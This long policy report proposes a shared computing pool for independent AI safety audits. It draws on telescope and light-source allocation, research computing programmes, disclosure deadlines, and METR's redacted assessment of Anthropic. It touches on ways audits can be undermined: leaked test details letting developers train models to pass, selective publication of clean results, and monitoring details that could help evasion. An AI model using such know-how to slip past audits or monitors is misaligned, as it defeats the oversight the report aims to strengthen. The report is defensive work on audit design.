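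Some observatories have applicants review each other's proposals. At ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, each team names one reviewer for every proposal it submits, who ranks ten proposals from other teams. The number of reviewers therefore grows with the number of proposals. Gemini, which has telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, uses the same idea for its monthly calls for proposals. This would be an inexpensive way to run an auditing pool, but applicants would see their competitors' unpublished tests.

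### Anonymous proposals

In 2014, Neill Reid, an astronomer at STScI, reported that proposals led by men had succeeded more often than those led by women in every Hubble cycle he examined, going back more than a decade. STScI first made applicants' names less prominent, then removed them completely in 2018. In the first fully anonymous round, reviewers accepted 12 of 138 proposals led by women (8.7 percent) and 28 of 351 led by men (8.0 percent).

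This was the first time in many years that women had done better, but the numbers are small. If reviewers had accepted one fewer proposal led by a woman, the two rates would have been equal. The result fits the view that names had been influencing reviewers, but a single round can't establish how much.

Newcomers also seem able to win time under anonymous review. In Webb's Cycle 5, 111 of the 240 people who led winning proposals, or 46 percent, had never led a Webb project before. But Webb is a young telescope, so many astronomers would have been newcomers under any system.

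Under the anonymity rules, applicants may not identify earlier work as their own, mention the team's expertise or say that a project is a student's thesis. Few applicants break the rules badly enough to be disqualified. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) lists five anonymity violations among 833 submissions. Hubble's reviewers consider the team's expertise only for the best proposals, after they have finished ranking.

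An auditing pool could copy this order, which would give an unknown university group a better chance against METR. It would work less well than in astronomy, because only a few groups study some of these questions and reviewers would often recognise a group by its method. Hiding the auditor's name also would not stop a reviewer from trying to protect the company the auditor plans to examine.

### How consistently reviewers rank proposals

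Some of the best evidence on how consistently reviewers judge comes from machine learning. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. A larger repeat in 2021 gave similar results. These experiments tested reviews of papers rather than proposals, but a computing pool for AI audits would draw many of its reviewers from the same community, and they would be judging work not yet done.

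Reviewers are therefore probably good at spotting weak proposals but poor at ranking the good ones. For the UK's smallest AI computing awards, staff sort applications into three tiers and choose partly at random within the top two. An auditing pool could also choose partly at random among proposals close to the cut-off. This would save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, and nobody could influence the draw. A slightly worse study would sometimes win, but that happens under ranking too.

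Pools also have to decide whether to give some teams less time than they asked for so that more teams can have some. In its 2025 competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) adjusted requests for ordinary processors according to their size and review score, and gave nothing to requests that scored below 2.1 out of 5. Hubble's reviewers, by contrast, must accept or reject a proposal as it stands.

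For audits, Hubble's rule is usually better. Suppose an auditor asks for 3,000 runs to look for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. With the full grant, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of missing it. If the committee cuts the grant to 1,000 runs, that chance rises to 37 percent, and a clean result is much weaker evidence about the model. INCITE asks applicants to link each set of runs to a milestone, which is a sensible compromise because the committee can remove a whole milestone instead of weakening all of them.

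### Where researchers can already apply for AI computing

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects. The National Science Foundation, which coordinates it, is now establishing an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, use the award within 12 months and make their results open. Their proposals can be no more than three pages long, and at least two people review each one.

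Safety evaluation qualifies. Dahan and colleagues list benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of suitable work, and interpretability is among NAIRR's research priorities. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes an award to doctoral students at the University of Utah, who are testing the reliability and trustworthiness of compressed language models.

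The speed of review is less certain. ALCF, one of the Department of Energy's computing centers, promises on its *NAIRR Program* page to decide by the end of the month on requests that arrive by the 15th. Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months for a decision, plus one to three weeks to set up the account. A smaller "start-up" request takes about two weeks to review, and the allocation lasts up to three months.

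The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Its Gateway route gives UK researchers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. A member of staff reviews each application, and successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. Those who have used over 90 percent of their hours can ask for 50 percent more.

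Gateway is open to work on robustness and bias detection, so most audits could probably qualify, although it does not list safety evaluation by name. But staff assess how novel each project's use of AI is and how well it fits government priorities, so a routine audit would be at a disadvantage. A small evaluation company doing industrial research must also cover at least 30 percent of its project's costs. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a full award is worth $25,000, so the company would have to spend about $10,700 of its own money.

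Larger UK awards are harder for auditors to get. The government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated in June 2026, describes a Rapid Access route that offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours, but only to small and medium-sized companies developing AI products. The Innovator route offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours and closed to applications in January.

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, invites researchers in its member countries to apply for time on machines such as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. In 2025 it added quicker routes for companies that develop AI, including a "fast lane" for awards of up to 50,000 GPU-hours. An academic auditor would probably have to apply through one of the calls for researchers and present the evaluation as a scientific project.

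INCITE also accepts AI projects from any country, but it suits few audits because its awards are so large. It expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. It suggests that teams look elsewhere if they want less than a fifth of the average award and have no strong need for these particular machines. On Frontier, where each node contains four GPUs, a fifth of the average award is about 165,000 node-hours, or 660,000 GPU-hours, which is 66 times a full Gateway award.

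INCITE is also meant for calculations that cannot run anywhere else, whereas thousands of separate agent runs can usually be spread across many smaller machines. OLCF (2026), the center that operates Frontier, highlights ten of the 2026 awards. Some of those teams are building AI models for chemistry or materials, but none of the ten projects is an evaluation of an AI system's safety. The centers also forbid information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on their systems. An auditor therefore could not use them to check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, which is one of the most important claims to test.

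### What a typical award would buy an auditor

In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) reproduce a request they consider excellent. It asks for 50,000 GPU-hours on A100s and time on another type of processor. The applicants found the newer H100s about twice as fast, so the GPU part is equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100-hours. The processors in Isambard-AI are similar to H100s, so a UK Gateway award is equivalent to about 10,000 H100-hours.

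The table converts both into work on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The estimate for agent runs assumes that the model reprocesses the whole history at each of 100 steps, which takes about 1.6 GPU-hours per run. Caching would reduce this a lot.

| Audit task | H100-hours | With a UK Gateway award | With the sample NAIRR request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model loaded for 20 business days | 10,800 | Almost once | Twice |
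| Run an agent 3,000 times | 4,800 | Twice | Five times |
| Train a large sparse autoencoder for one layer | 8,000 to 40,000 | Once at best | Three times at best |
| Fine-tune every weight for five hours on 256 GPUs | 1,280 | Seven times | 19 times |

These awards are large enough for serious work on an open-weight model. Even the modest Gateway award is enough for a fair search for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, plus a second search as a control. The fine-tuning row is the least realistic because the auditor needs 256 connected GPUs at once, which a grant of hours does not guarantee.

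Michael and Middelkoop also praise a request for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year. At the average price on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would pay for about 8,700 agent runs, but it would pay for only about 34 runs as long as an attempt at one PaperBench paper. A small token grant is therefore useful for testing a closed model on short tasks, but nearly useless for finding rare faults on long ones.

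Neither kind of award would be enough for a major incident. The NAIRR machines that researchers can apply to use have about 1,360 H100s or similar chips in total. They are spread across five sites and shared with many other projects. Reading transcripts at the speed in METR's reported proposal would take more than 1,000 of these chips.

### A sample year

Suppose an auditing pool rents 256 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour. This costs $5.6 million and provides about 2 million usable GPU-hours after repairs and idle time. A planned study might compare ten conditions, such as different agent scaffolds or controls, with 3,000 long runs of each. That takes about 50,000 GPU-hours. A replication that repeats only the two most important conditions takes about 10,000. The pool might divide its year like this:

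| Use | GPU-hours | Who decides | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned studies | 1,000,000 | A panel, every three months | 20 studies |
| Replications | 400,000 | The same panel, in a separate ranking | 40 replications |
| Urgent incidents | 400,000 | The director, within two days | Nine weeks of the whole machine |
| Pilot tests | 200,000 | One reviewer, within a week | 50 pilots of 4,000 hours |

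The incident reserve has to be large because investigators need many processors at once. With all 256, they could read nearly 100 million tokens a minute on optimistic assumptions. Searching 30,000 transcripts of a million tokens each would then take about five hours, during which planned studies would have to pause. The pool could limit these interruptions, as Webb does, by setting the nine weeks as a maximum and warning applicants that they might lose a week.

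If no incident occurs, up to $1 million of reserved computing would go to waste. The pool could release a quarter of the reserve every three months and give what is left over to replications, which can start at short notice because their methods already exist. It would still need to keep some hours until the end of the year, since incidents are not spread evenly over time.

The reviewing workload would be manageable if demand stayed near INCITE's level. The 20 planned studies would then attract 40 proposals a year, and if five reviewers spent three hours each on every proposal, the panel would need 600 hours. At Webb's level of competition, 360 proposals would take 5,400 hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. Applicants would also spend far more time writing proposals that failed. If requests grew that much, the pool should probably limit first-stage proposals to a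 single page.

This plan works only for models the pool can run itself. For a closed model, the panel would have to allocate tokens that the developer had agreed to supply.

### Models change faster than panels meet

A proposal to test a particular frontier model could be out of date before a panel read it. INCITE's awards start almost ten months after its call for proposals opens. Even the UK's Gateway route takes about a month, while SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 before its release.

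The best remedy is to approve a test before anyone knows which model it will examine. The auditor would win the right to run its test on, say, the next three frontier models that meet a stated description, much as an astronomer can win telescope time for a supernova that has not yet appeared. The panel could take three months to review the science, and the auditor could still start within two days of getting access. The award should specify the number of runs and cap the GPU-hours, because a new model may need more computing per run than the last one.

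Standing awards would make the pool's schedule less predictable. If three developers released models in the same week, several auditors would want to use the pool at the same time, and some would have to wait or rent processors at the market price. The panel would also approve methods that might not suit the next model. A short technical check before each use would catch some unsuitable methods, but it would take a day or two out of an already short test period.

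None of this helps an auditor test a model before release if the developer does not give the auditor access by then. The pool could still support tests after release, when the results would matter to customers and for the next version of the model.

### A proposal can reveal the test

Reviewers want to know exactly what an auditor will do. If those details reach the developer, it could train the model to pass the audit, or its staff could unconsciously adjust the model in that direction. Astronomers who apply for telescope time worry that competitors will steal their ideas, but a leaked proposal does not change the objects they observe.

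NAIRR's process shows how a leak could happen. After the scientific review, a committee matches successful proposals to computing resources. Every organisation that supplies those resources has a representative on the committee, including private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. An applicant who wants only government-funded machines can ask to keep the proposal hidden from the companies, but one who wants OpenAI's tokens cannot. NAIRR also publishes information about the projects it supports, including titles and abstracts.

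An auditing pool could split each proposal into two parts. The whole panel would read a general description of the claim, the method and the computing required. Two or three reviewers without ties to any developer would read a sealed part containing the actual prompts and scoring rules. The auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that changes if the file does. This would let the auditor prove later that it did not change the test after seeing the results. The pool would announce the project only after the auditor had finished.

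Sealing part of a proposal would weaken review, because fewer people could notice a mistake in the details. In one of Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection tests, the probe had largely learned to tell "no" from "yes", and reviewers who read only a general description could easily miss an error like that. The pool could reduce this problem by letting the full panel examine the sealed part after the study, before the auditor publishes.

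On a closed model, test cases may also stop being secret after the first run, because the prompts pass through the developer's machines. An auditor could hold back half its test cases for a later version. But if it has 3,000 runs and holds back 1,500, its chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour in the first round of testing falls from 95 to 78 percent. It would need twice as large a grant to hold back half its cases without lowering that chance.

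### Reviewers with ties to developers

Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, own shares in one or rely on free tokens from one, and others hope to be hired by one. A reviewer with such ties could have a financial reason to reject a study that might embarrass the company, or to approve one that might embarrass a rival. STScI considers conflicts of interest when it assigns proposals, but astronomers' conflicts usually involve other teams of astronomers.

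An auditing pool could exclude from all its panels anyone who works for, advises or holds shares in a frontier developer. People with weaker ties to a developer, such as a grant of API credits, could stay but would not review studies of that developer or its direct competitors. The pool should publish each reviewer's interests. It should also accept appeals over breaches of these rules, as INCITE does for procedural errors, but not over scientific merit.

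Strict rules would remove some of the best reviewers. Scientists who know the wider field could partly replace them, and Hubble's panels already combine such scientists with close specialists. Statisticians, computer security researchers and people who run drug trials can judge much of an audit's design without having worked on a frontier model. They might miss a problem specific to language models, so each panel would still need a few specialists.

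Outside reviewers who do not depend on the companies would probably expect payment, since they would gain less from progress in the field than astronomers who review Hubble proposals gain from progress in theirs. At $150 an hour, 600 hours of reviewing would cost $90,000 a year, only 1.6 percent of what the pool spends on processors.

Governments can also have conflicts of interest. The Department of Energy must approve every INCITE project, and the UK's business department takes part in assessing Gateway applications. If a government is a developer's customer, its officials might prefer not to fund an awkward study of that developer. A pool that uses public money could require officials to publish their reasons whenever they overrule the panel, which would not prevent interference but would make it harder to hide.

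### Routine checks lose to novel studies

Scientific panels favor projects that could lead to discoveries. Two of Hubble's three grades concern a project's impact, and INCITE makes awards mainly for potential impact. That makes sense for telescopes and most research computing, but an audit can be valuable even if it finds nothing surprising, because customers and regulators need to know whether a claim is true and whether it is still true after the developer updates the model.

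In a single ranking, a proposal to repeat an earlier test would usually lose to a proposal for a new method. For example, one proposal might try a new way of reading a model's intentions from its activations, while another might repeat last year's test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, this time on a new version of the model. Most researchers would find the first more interesting, but a regulator might need the second more urgently.

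A separate budget for replications, as in the sample year, avoids this competition. Reviewers would rank the replication proposals by how many people rely on the claim, how much harm would follow if it were false, and how weak the existing evidence is. Reserving time for routine audits need not mean accepting poor ones. INCITE offers a precedent by committing 10 percent of its time to early-career researchers. It considers their proposals separately but holds them to the normal standard, and in the 2026 round reviewers rated 33 of the 37 as having high or medium merit.

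Reserving time for replications leaves less for new studies. The 400,000 GPU-hours for replications in the sample year would be enough for eight more planned studies, one of which might find a kind of failure that no existing test can detect. A new pool might therefore start with a smaller share for replications and increase it as auditors develop more tests worth repeating.

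## Exclusive periods, paid use and control of results

After an auditor wins computing time and runs a test, someone has to decide who may see the results and when. Scientific facilities use the word "proprietary" for two very different rules about this. Observatories usually give a team sole use of its data for a fixed period, then open the data to everyone. X-ray light sources let a company pay for its time and keep its results secret permanently. AI auditors might benefit from a short delay like the one at observatories, but if developers could buy secrecy, they could use it to hide bad results.

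### Current rules at telescopes and light sources

On most Webb projects, a team has sole access to its data for 12 months after they enter the archive, according to STScI's *JWST Key Policies*. If the team observes on several dates, each visit has its own 12 months. Teams can choose a shorter period or none. Under STScI's *Policy 2*, the period starts only when the data are in a form that astronomers can analyse, so slow processing doesn't shorten it. Under STScI's *Exclusive Access Period*, the director may extend the period in limited cases.

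The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Proprietary Periods and Observational Data Access* doubles the usual maximum time that observers have exclusive access to their data, from 12 to 24 months, starting with the first observing semester of 2026.

| Project | Exclusive period |
|---|---|
| Webb, very small to medium | 12 months, or 0, 3 or 6 if the team prefers |
| Webb, large | None, unless the team justifies one and STScI agrees |
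| NRAO, most projects | Up to 24 months |
| NRAO, sudden events such as an exploding star | Up to 6 months, decided case by case |
| NRAO, time that the director gives out | Usually up to 6 months, sometimes none |

Webb teams also get some protection from rivals who want to make the same observation. STScI publishes the targets of approved projects and normally rejects a later proposal for the same target with the same instrument settings and a similar exposure time. A rival can still get approval by giving a good scientific reason for repeating the observation.

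Light sources have the opposite default. At the Advanced Photon Source, a US Department of Energy facility near Chicago, time is free for research that the user means to publish, according to the facility's *Proprietary vs. Non-proprietary Users*. Users who want to keep their data private must say so before the experiment and pay by the hour from an account funded in advance. The facility charges for setting up and aligning samples as well as for collecting data, and it bills part of an hour as a full hour. Its rules don't state the hourly rate, which users get from an account specialist.

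Even proprietary experiments can leave a small public record. The Advanced Photon Source asked companies doing such work for a project title that the Department of Energy could release, according to *Users Information*, an archived page from 2020.

### Arguments over exclusive periods

Astronomers defend exclusive periods mainly as a reward for preparation. An opinion piece excerpted in Slashdot's *NASA's Plan To Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy* describes an astronomer who spends years on an idea and months on a proposal, then sees someone else take the data from a public archive and publish first. Without an exclusive period, the proposing team would have to rush its analysis. Rushing would be hardest for small teams and students, who can't assign ten people to a new dataset. NRAO gave students 24 months for thesis data when its normal limit was 12.

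Jackie Faherty, an astrophysicist in New York, worked with some of Webb's earliest data, which STScI released quickly to show what the telescope could do. She told WRKF (2023) that she fully supports open data from public telescopes, but added, "I do not love the pressure that comes with a zero proprietary period".

The main drawback of exclusive periods is delay. Taxpayers fund these telescopes, but for a year most of them, including most astronomers, can't see the data. Exclusive periods can also waste effort, because other teams may plan new observations or build theories without knowing about a result that already exists. However, open data can waste effort too, when several teams analyse the same observation at once.

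In August 2022, the White House announced open-data policies that conflicted with the James Webb Space Telescope's one-year exclusive period. NASA then wanted to cut the period to six months as a first step, according to Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?* (2023). But *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data* reports that NASA's written agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specify one year. The default for most Webb projects is still 12 months.

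Webb's rule for large projects seems a good compromise. The teams that use the most of a scarce public resource have to share their data soonest, and they usually have enough people to analyse it quickly. A computing pool for AI audits could likewise give larger grants shorter exclusive periods.

### What racing does to quality

Scientists would have a stronger case for some protection if they do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this in structural biology, where researchers grow crystals of a protein, take them to an X-ray light source and work out the protein's shape from the data. They then deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected the data and when they deposited the structure. The archive also scores each structure's quality by objective measures,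 such as how much detail the X-ray data can resolve.

Hill and Stein started with 128,876 structures from 1971 to 2018. They kept a structure only if it was the first of its protein and the only one in its paper. These and a few other exclusions left 20,434. They then used facts scientists would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often others would cite each structure. They called this prediction the project's potential.

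They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential projects were in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. The rate for high-potential projects was about 4 percentage points higher. Scientists also finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months faster, but the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

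Important proteins might simply be harder to work with. Hill and Stein checked this in several ways:

- When they controlled for the size and complexity of the protein, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth.
- When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.
- They looked separately at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose mission was to map many proteins, and who published papers on only 19 percent of them, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as potential rose.
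- In a survey experiment, scientists who were led to believe that a project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Assuming about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty in the cost per structure.

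This is strong evidence that racing harms quality, but weaker evidence for exclusive periods, which the study did not vary. The biologists had sole use of their own data until they deposited a structure, and the archive could then withhold the structure for up to a year. They raced anyway, because a rival could grow its own crystal. Exclusive access to data protects a team only if others can't easily produce the same data.

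On average, the mapping groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other scientists. Their proteins were simpler, which may explain some of the difference, but the groups show that scientists can release data quickly without doing careless work when their careers don't depend on being first. Being beaten may also matter less than scientists fear. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention.

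### An exclusive period for auditors

AI auditors are more like the biologists than the astronomers, because any evaluator with access to a model can run a similar test on it. A pool could not copy STScI's ban on duplicates, because audits often need to repeat tests. The pool would keep tests secret until they finished, so its staff could check for overlap privately and, if both teams agree, put them in touch so that they can publish on the same day.

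The developer is the rival best placed to pre-empt an auditor. On a closed model, it could read the auditor's prompts and the model's answers, fix any fault they reveal, and publish its own reassuring account before the auditor has finished. NRAO staff can likewise open any team's data for technical work, but until the exclusive period ends they may not disclose the data or use them for science without the team's recorded permission. A developer could accept the same rule for audit records, with an exception for stopping serious harm.

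Twelve months would be far too long for an audit, because many customers would have moved to a newer model by then. METR's recent work suggests that much less time is enough. It published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident ten days after its last visit to OpenAI, and its assessment of Anthropic seven days after its staff finished there. University groups have fewer people and may need longer, so 90 days from the last run seems a reasonable limit. The auditor would then release the full record of its runs, except test cases it was saving for a later model.

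Salaried evaluators at an organisation like METR may not need even 90 days. Like the mapping groups in Hill and Stein's study, they have jobs that depend less on publishing first. A doctoral student who has spent a year designing a test has more to lose if someone else publishes first.

### Findings that cannot wait

Some findings are too dangerous to keep private for 90 days. If an auditor discovers that a simple prompt makes a widely used model give real help with a biological weapon, the developer needs to know the same day, but publishing the prompt immediately would help attackers.

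Software security researchers have worked with this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a fixed period to issue a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally given 45 days. When the deadline passes, the researcher can publish the flaw even if no fix exists. This gives companies a reason to hurry and prevents them from keeping a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

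The deadline works because the researcher can publish without the company's permission. An AI auditor who has signed an agreement with the developer often needs its permission, so the contract would have to set the deadline before the work began. The developer would have little reason to agree to one after seeing the result.

Fixing a model is also more complicated than fixing a program. The developer may train the model to refuse one dangerous prompt while leaving it willing to answer a slightly different one, so the auditor will need time and computing power to check the fix. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. The same prompt may also work on several companies' models, so the auditor may have to warn all of those companies.

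For these reasons, the deadline should apply to disclosing that a finding exists and how serious it is, and the auditor should be able to withhold the method for longer. Customers and officials can learn a great deal from a report that a model gave dangerous help in 40 of 100 attempts, even if the report doesn't reveal how to get that help. If people are already being harmed, the deadline should be within days.

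### Buying a test and burying the result

Letting paying users keep their results secret does little harm at a light source. A drug company brings its own crystal, pays for the hours and learns something about its own product. To sell a drug later, it still has to satisfy a regulator with other evidence. The public loses a contribution to science, but the fee covers the cost of the time.

An AI developer could use the same arrangement to choose its own evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a thousand runs on average, and the developer pays for a test of 1,000 runs. The test has a 37 percent chance of finding no misbehavior. If the developer buys three such tests and publishes only the best one, its chance of having a clean report rises to 75 percent. If it had to publish all three, the chance that all were clean would be 5 percent. On a model the size of Kimi K2, each test would cost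 about $4,000 in computing, too little to deter a developer.

Even if every test in this example were honest and well designed, and the evaluators softened none of their findings, the published record would still mislead readers because they could not see the other tests.

The Advanced Photon Source's rules offer a partial remedy, because users must declare private work before the experiment and may have to supply a public title. A pool could require developers to register each paid test before it starts, giving the model version, the claim, the evaluator and the number of runs. It would publish the entry on a fixed date whatever the result. Medical journals began a similar practice in 2005 by refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

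A public entry would show that a test had taken place but not its results. The pool should therefore also require a developer that cites any paid test in support of a claim to release the results of every registered test of that claim on the same model. The developer could still keep all the results private, but then it could not advertise any of them.

Banning private tests altogether would probably be a mistake. Developers should test unfinished models early and often, and they would buy fewer outside tests if each failure became public. The pool could let them keep tests of unfinished models private until release and then publish the entries. A developer could avoid the system by testing only with its own staff, but readers would know that no outsider had checked its claims.

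### When the developer holds the data

Astronomers have exclusive use of their observing data for a limited time and then have to share them. In AI audits, the company being audited is usually the one that wants to withhold data, and its right to do so often has no end date. Exclusive periods can protect an auditor from rivals, but they do not stop a developer from removing evidence from the auditor's report.

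METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the clearest example so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw figures on training, computing, staff numbers and unreleased models, and used the free tokens Anthropic provided mostly to analyse data.

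METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which METR found was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a reader with only this evidence can't easily tell a slight speed-up from a near tripling.

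Most of the evidence that might have narrowed the range was missing, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other scientists might have interpreted the evidence differently but can't see it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

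The public still learned things through this arrangement that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only readers of the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

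METR could also disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had written more bluntly that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. The redaction right does not seem to have stopped METR from publishing unwelcome conclusions, and its main effect has been to keep readers from judging them.

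### Confidentiality and open evidence

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help people misuse models, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions.

Its reason for the November redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, can be both commercial and public-spirited. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too fast would not want every company to learn how the leader doubled its pace, but the leader also profits from keeping its methods secret.

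*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for releasing as much evidence as possible. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face incident but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditors to only verify companies' claims, because most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that investigators should produce and publish new evidence, so that other scientists don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement.

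Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies would learn from one another about safety in enough detail to copy what works, which they can rarely do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company, which is impossible if evaluators publish only a verdict.

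Whether the benefit to other companies conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting depends on the subject. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help competitors be safer and would probably do little to make their models more capable, although it might help someone evade the monitoring. An account of what makes research faster would help competitors speed up their own research. METR's November assessment was about the speed of research, so it is close to the hardest case for Cotra's argument. Anthropic's reason would be much less convincing for a report on whether a model hides its objectives.

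Cotra acknowledges that investigators have too little time to publish everything, and that the Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code. Some evidence is therefore missing because the evaluators didn't publish it. A computing pool could help by paying someone to prepare prompts and code for release.

Applying the telescopes' fixed period to the developer could resolve much of the conflict over commercial secrets. A redaction would expire after, say, 12 months, and the evaluator would then publish the missing text. If Anthropic is making two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year, as METR estimates, most details of how it trained a model a year ago have probably lost much of their value to competitors. A few secrets stay valuable longer, such as an unusual training method that no rival has discovered, and redactions of information that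 would help someone build a weapon or break into a system should not expire automatically. The developer could ask for an extension in both cases.

### Terms for a publication rule

A pool could put the following terms into every agreement before an auditor starts work. The periods are judgements and would need adjusting with experience.

1. **Registration.** The auditor records the claim, the model version and the planned number of runs in a sealed entry. The pool publishes the entry when the test ends, even if the auditor or the developer abandons it.
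2. **Exclusive period.** The auditor has up to 90 days after the last run to publish, and less if its grant was large. Until then, the developer may use the records to prevent serious harm but may not publish from them.
3. **Urgent findings.** The auditor tells the developer within a day. It may publish the existence and seriousness of the danger after 30 days, or after seven if people are already being harmed, and may keep the method back for longer.
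4. **Redaction.** The developer has 14 days to ask for redactions, and only on grounds of security, privacy or specific trade secrets. The auditor marks each one, gives the reason, and states how much its conclusions depend on the missing evidence.
5. **Expiry.** Redacted trade secrets become public after 12 months unless an independent reader, who has seen the full text and has no ties to the developer or its competitors, agrees to an extension.
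6. **Paid tests.** The same registration rule applies. A developer that cites one paid test of a claim has to release all of them.

The independent reader would also settle disputes over redactions under the fourth term. METR's agreement with Anthropic had no published role for such a person. Reading one long report and its redactions might take only a week, but it could be difficult to find someone with enough expertise and no ties to any developer.

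Developers would probably object most to expiry, because it would limit a power they now hold indefinitely. If a pool had to concede something to reach an agreement, it could accept a longer period before expiry, perhaps two years. It should not give up registration or the auditor's right to say what is missing, because without them readers would not know there was anything to ask for.

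## Facility staff and shared hosting of models

An auditor with a grant of computing time still has a lot of engineering to do, such as loading the model across many processors, recording the right activations and finding out why a run crashed. Scientists who visit an X-ray light source seldom do the equivalent work alone, because the facility employs people who know the instrument. The closest existing facility in AI is the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps open-weight models running so that many researchers can experiment on their internals.

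### What facility staff do

A light source sends X-rays from a ring-shaped machine down many beamlines, each with its own experimental station and a few resident scientists. Before the proposal deadline, these scientists tell applicants whether an idea is feasible, for example whether a crystal is big enough to give a clear signal. They align the beam and set up the detectors before a visit, teach newcomers to use the equipment, and help when something breaks at night.

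Many users no longer travel to the facility. Protein researchers often post frozen crystals, which a robot places in the beam while the researchers control the experiment from home. For some routine measurements, users post their samples and the staff do everything else. Staff also keep some instrument time for their own research. This helps attract good scientists to what is largely a service job, and people who depend on an instrument for their own work tend to notice its faults.

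Supercomputer centres have similar staff. They maintain the software, run training courses and help users adapt programs to run on thousands of processors. The centres often assign a staff scientist to advise the largest projects.

The effect of this help on users' output is hard to measure because facilities rarely withhold it from a comparable group. Its cost is easier to estimate. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding FabAID, a data service for scientists, with $24.5 million over five years. According to CHTC's *NSF announces investment to shape the nation's future data backbone*, the project supports more than 15 full-time employees in Madison, Wisconsin. That comes to at most $327,000 per employee per year, and probably much less, because partner universities share the money.

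An auditing pool might recover the cost of hiring engineers if they reduce the number of wasted runs. Suppose the pool spends $5.6 million a year on processors, as in the sample year, and software faults spoil 20 percent of the work. If two engineers reduced this to 5 percent, they would save $840,000 worth of computing and cost at most $654,000. If faults spoiled only 8 percent of the work, reducing this to 5 percent would save $168,000, and the pool would need other reasons to hire them.

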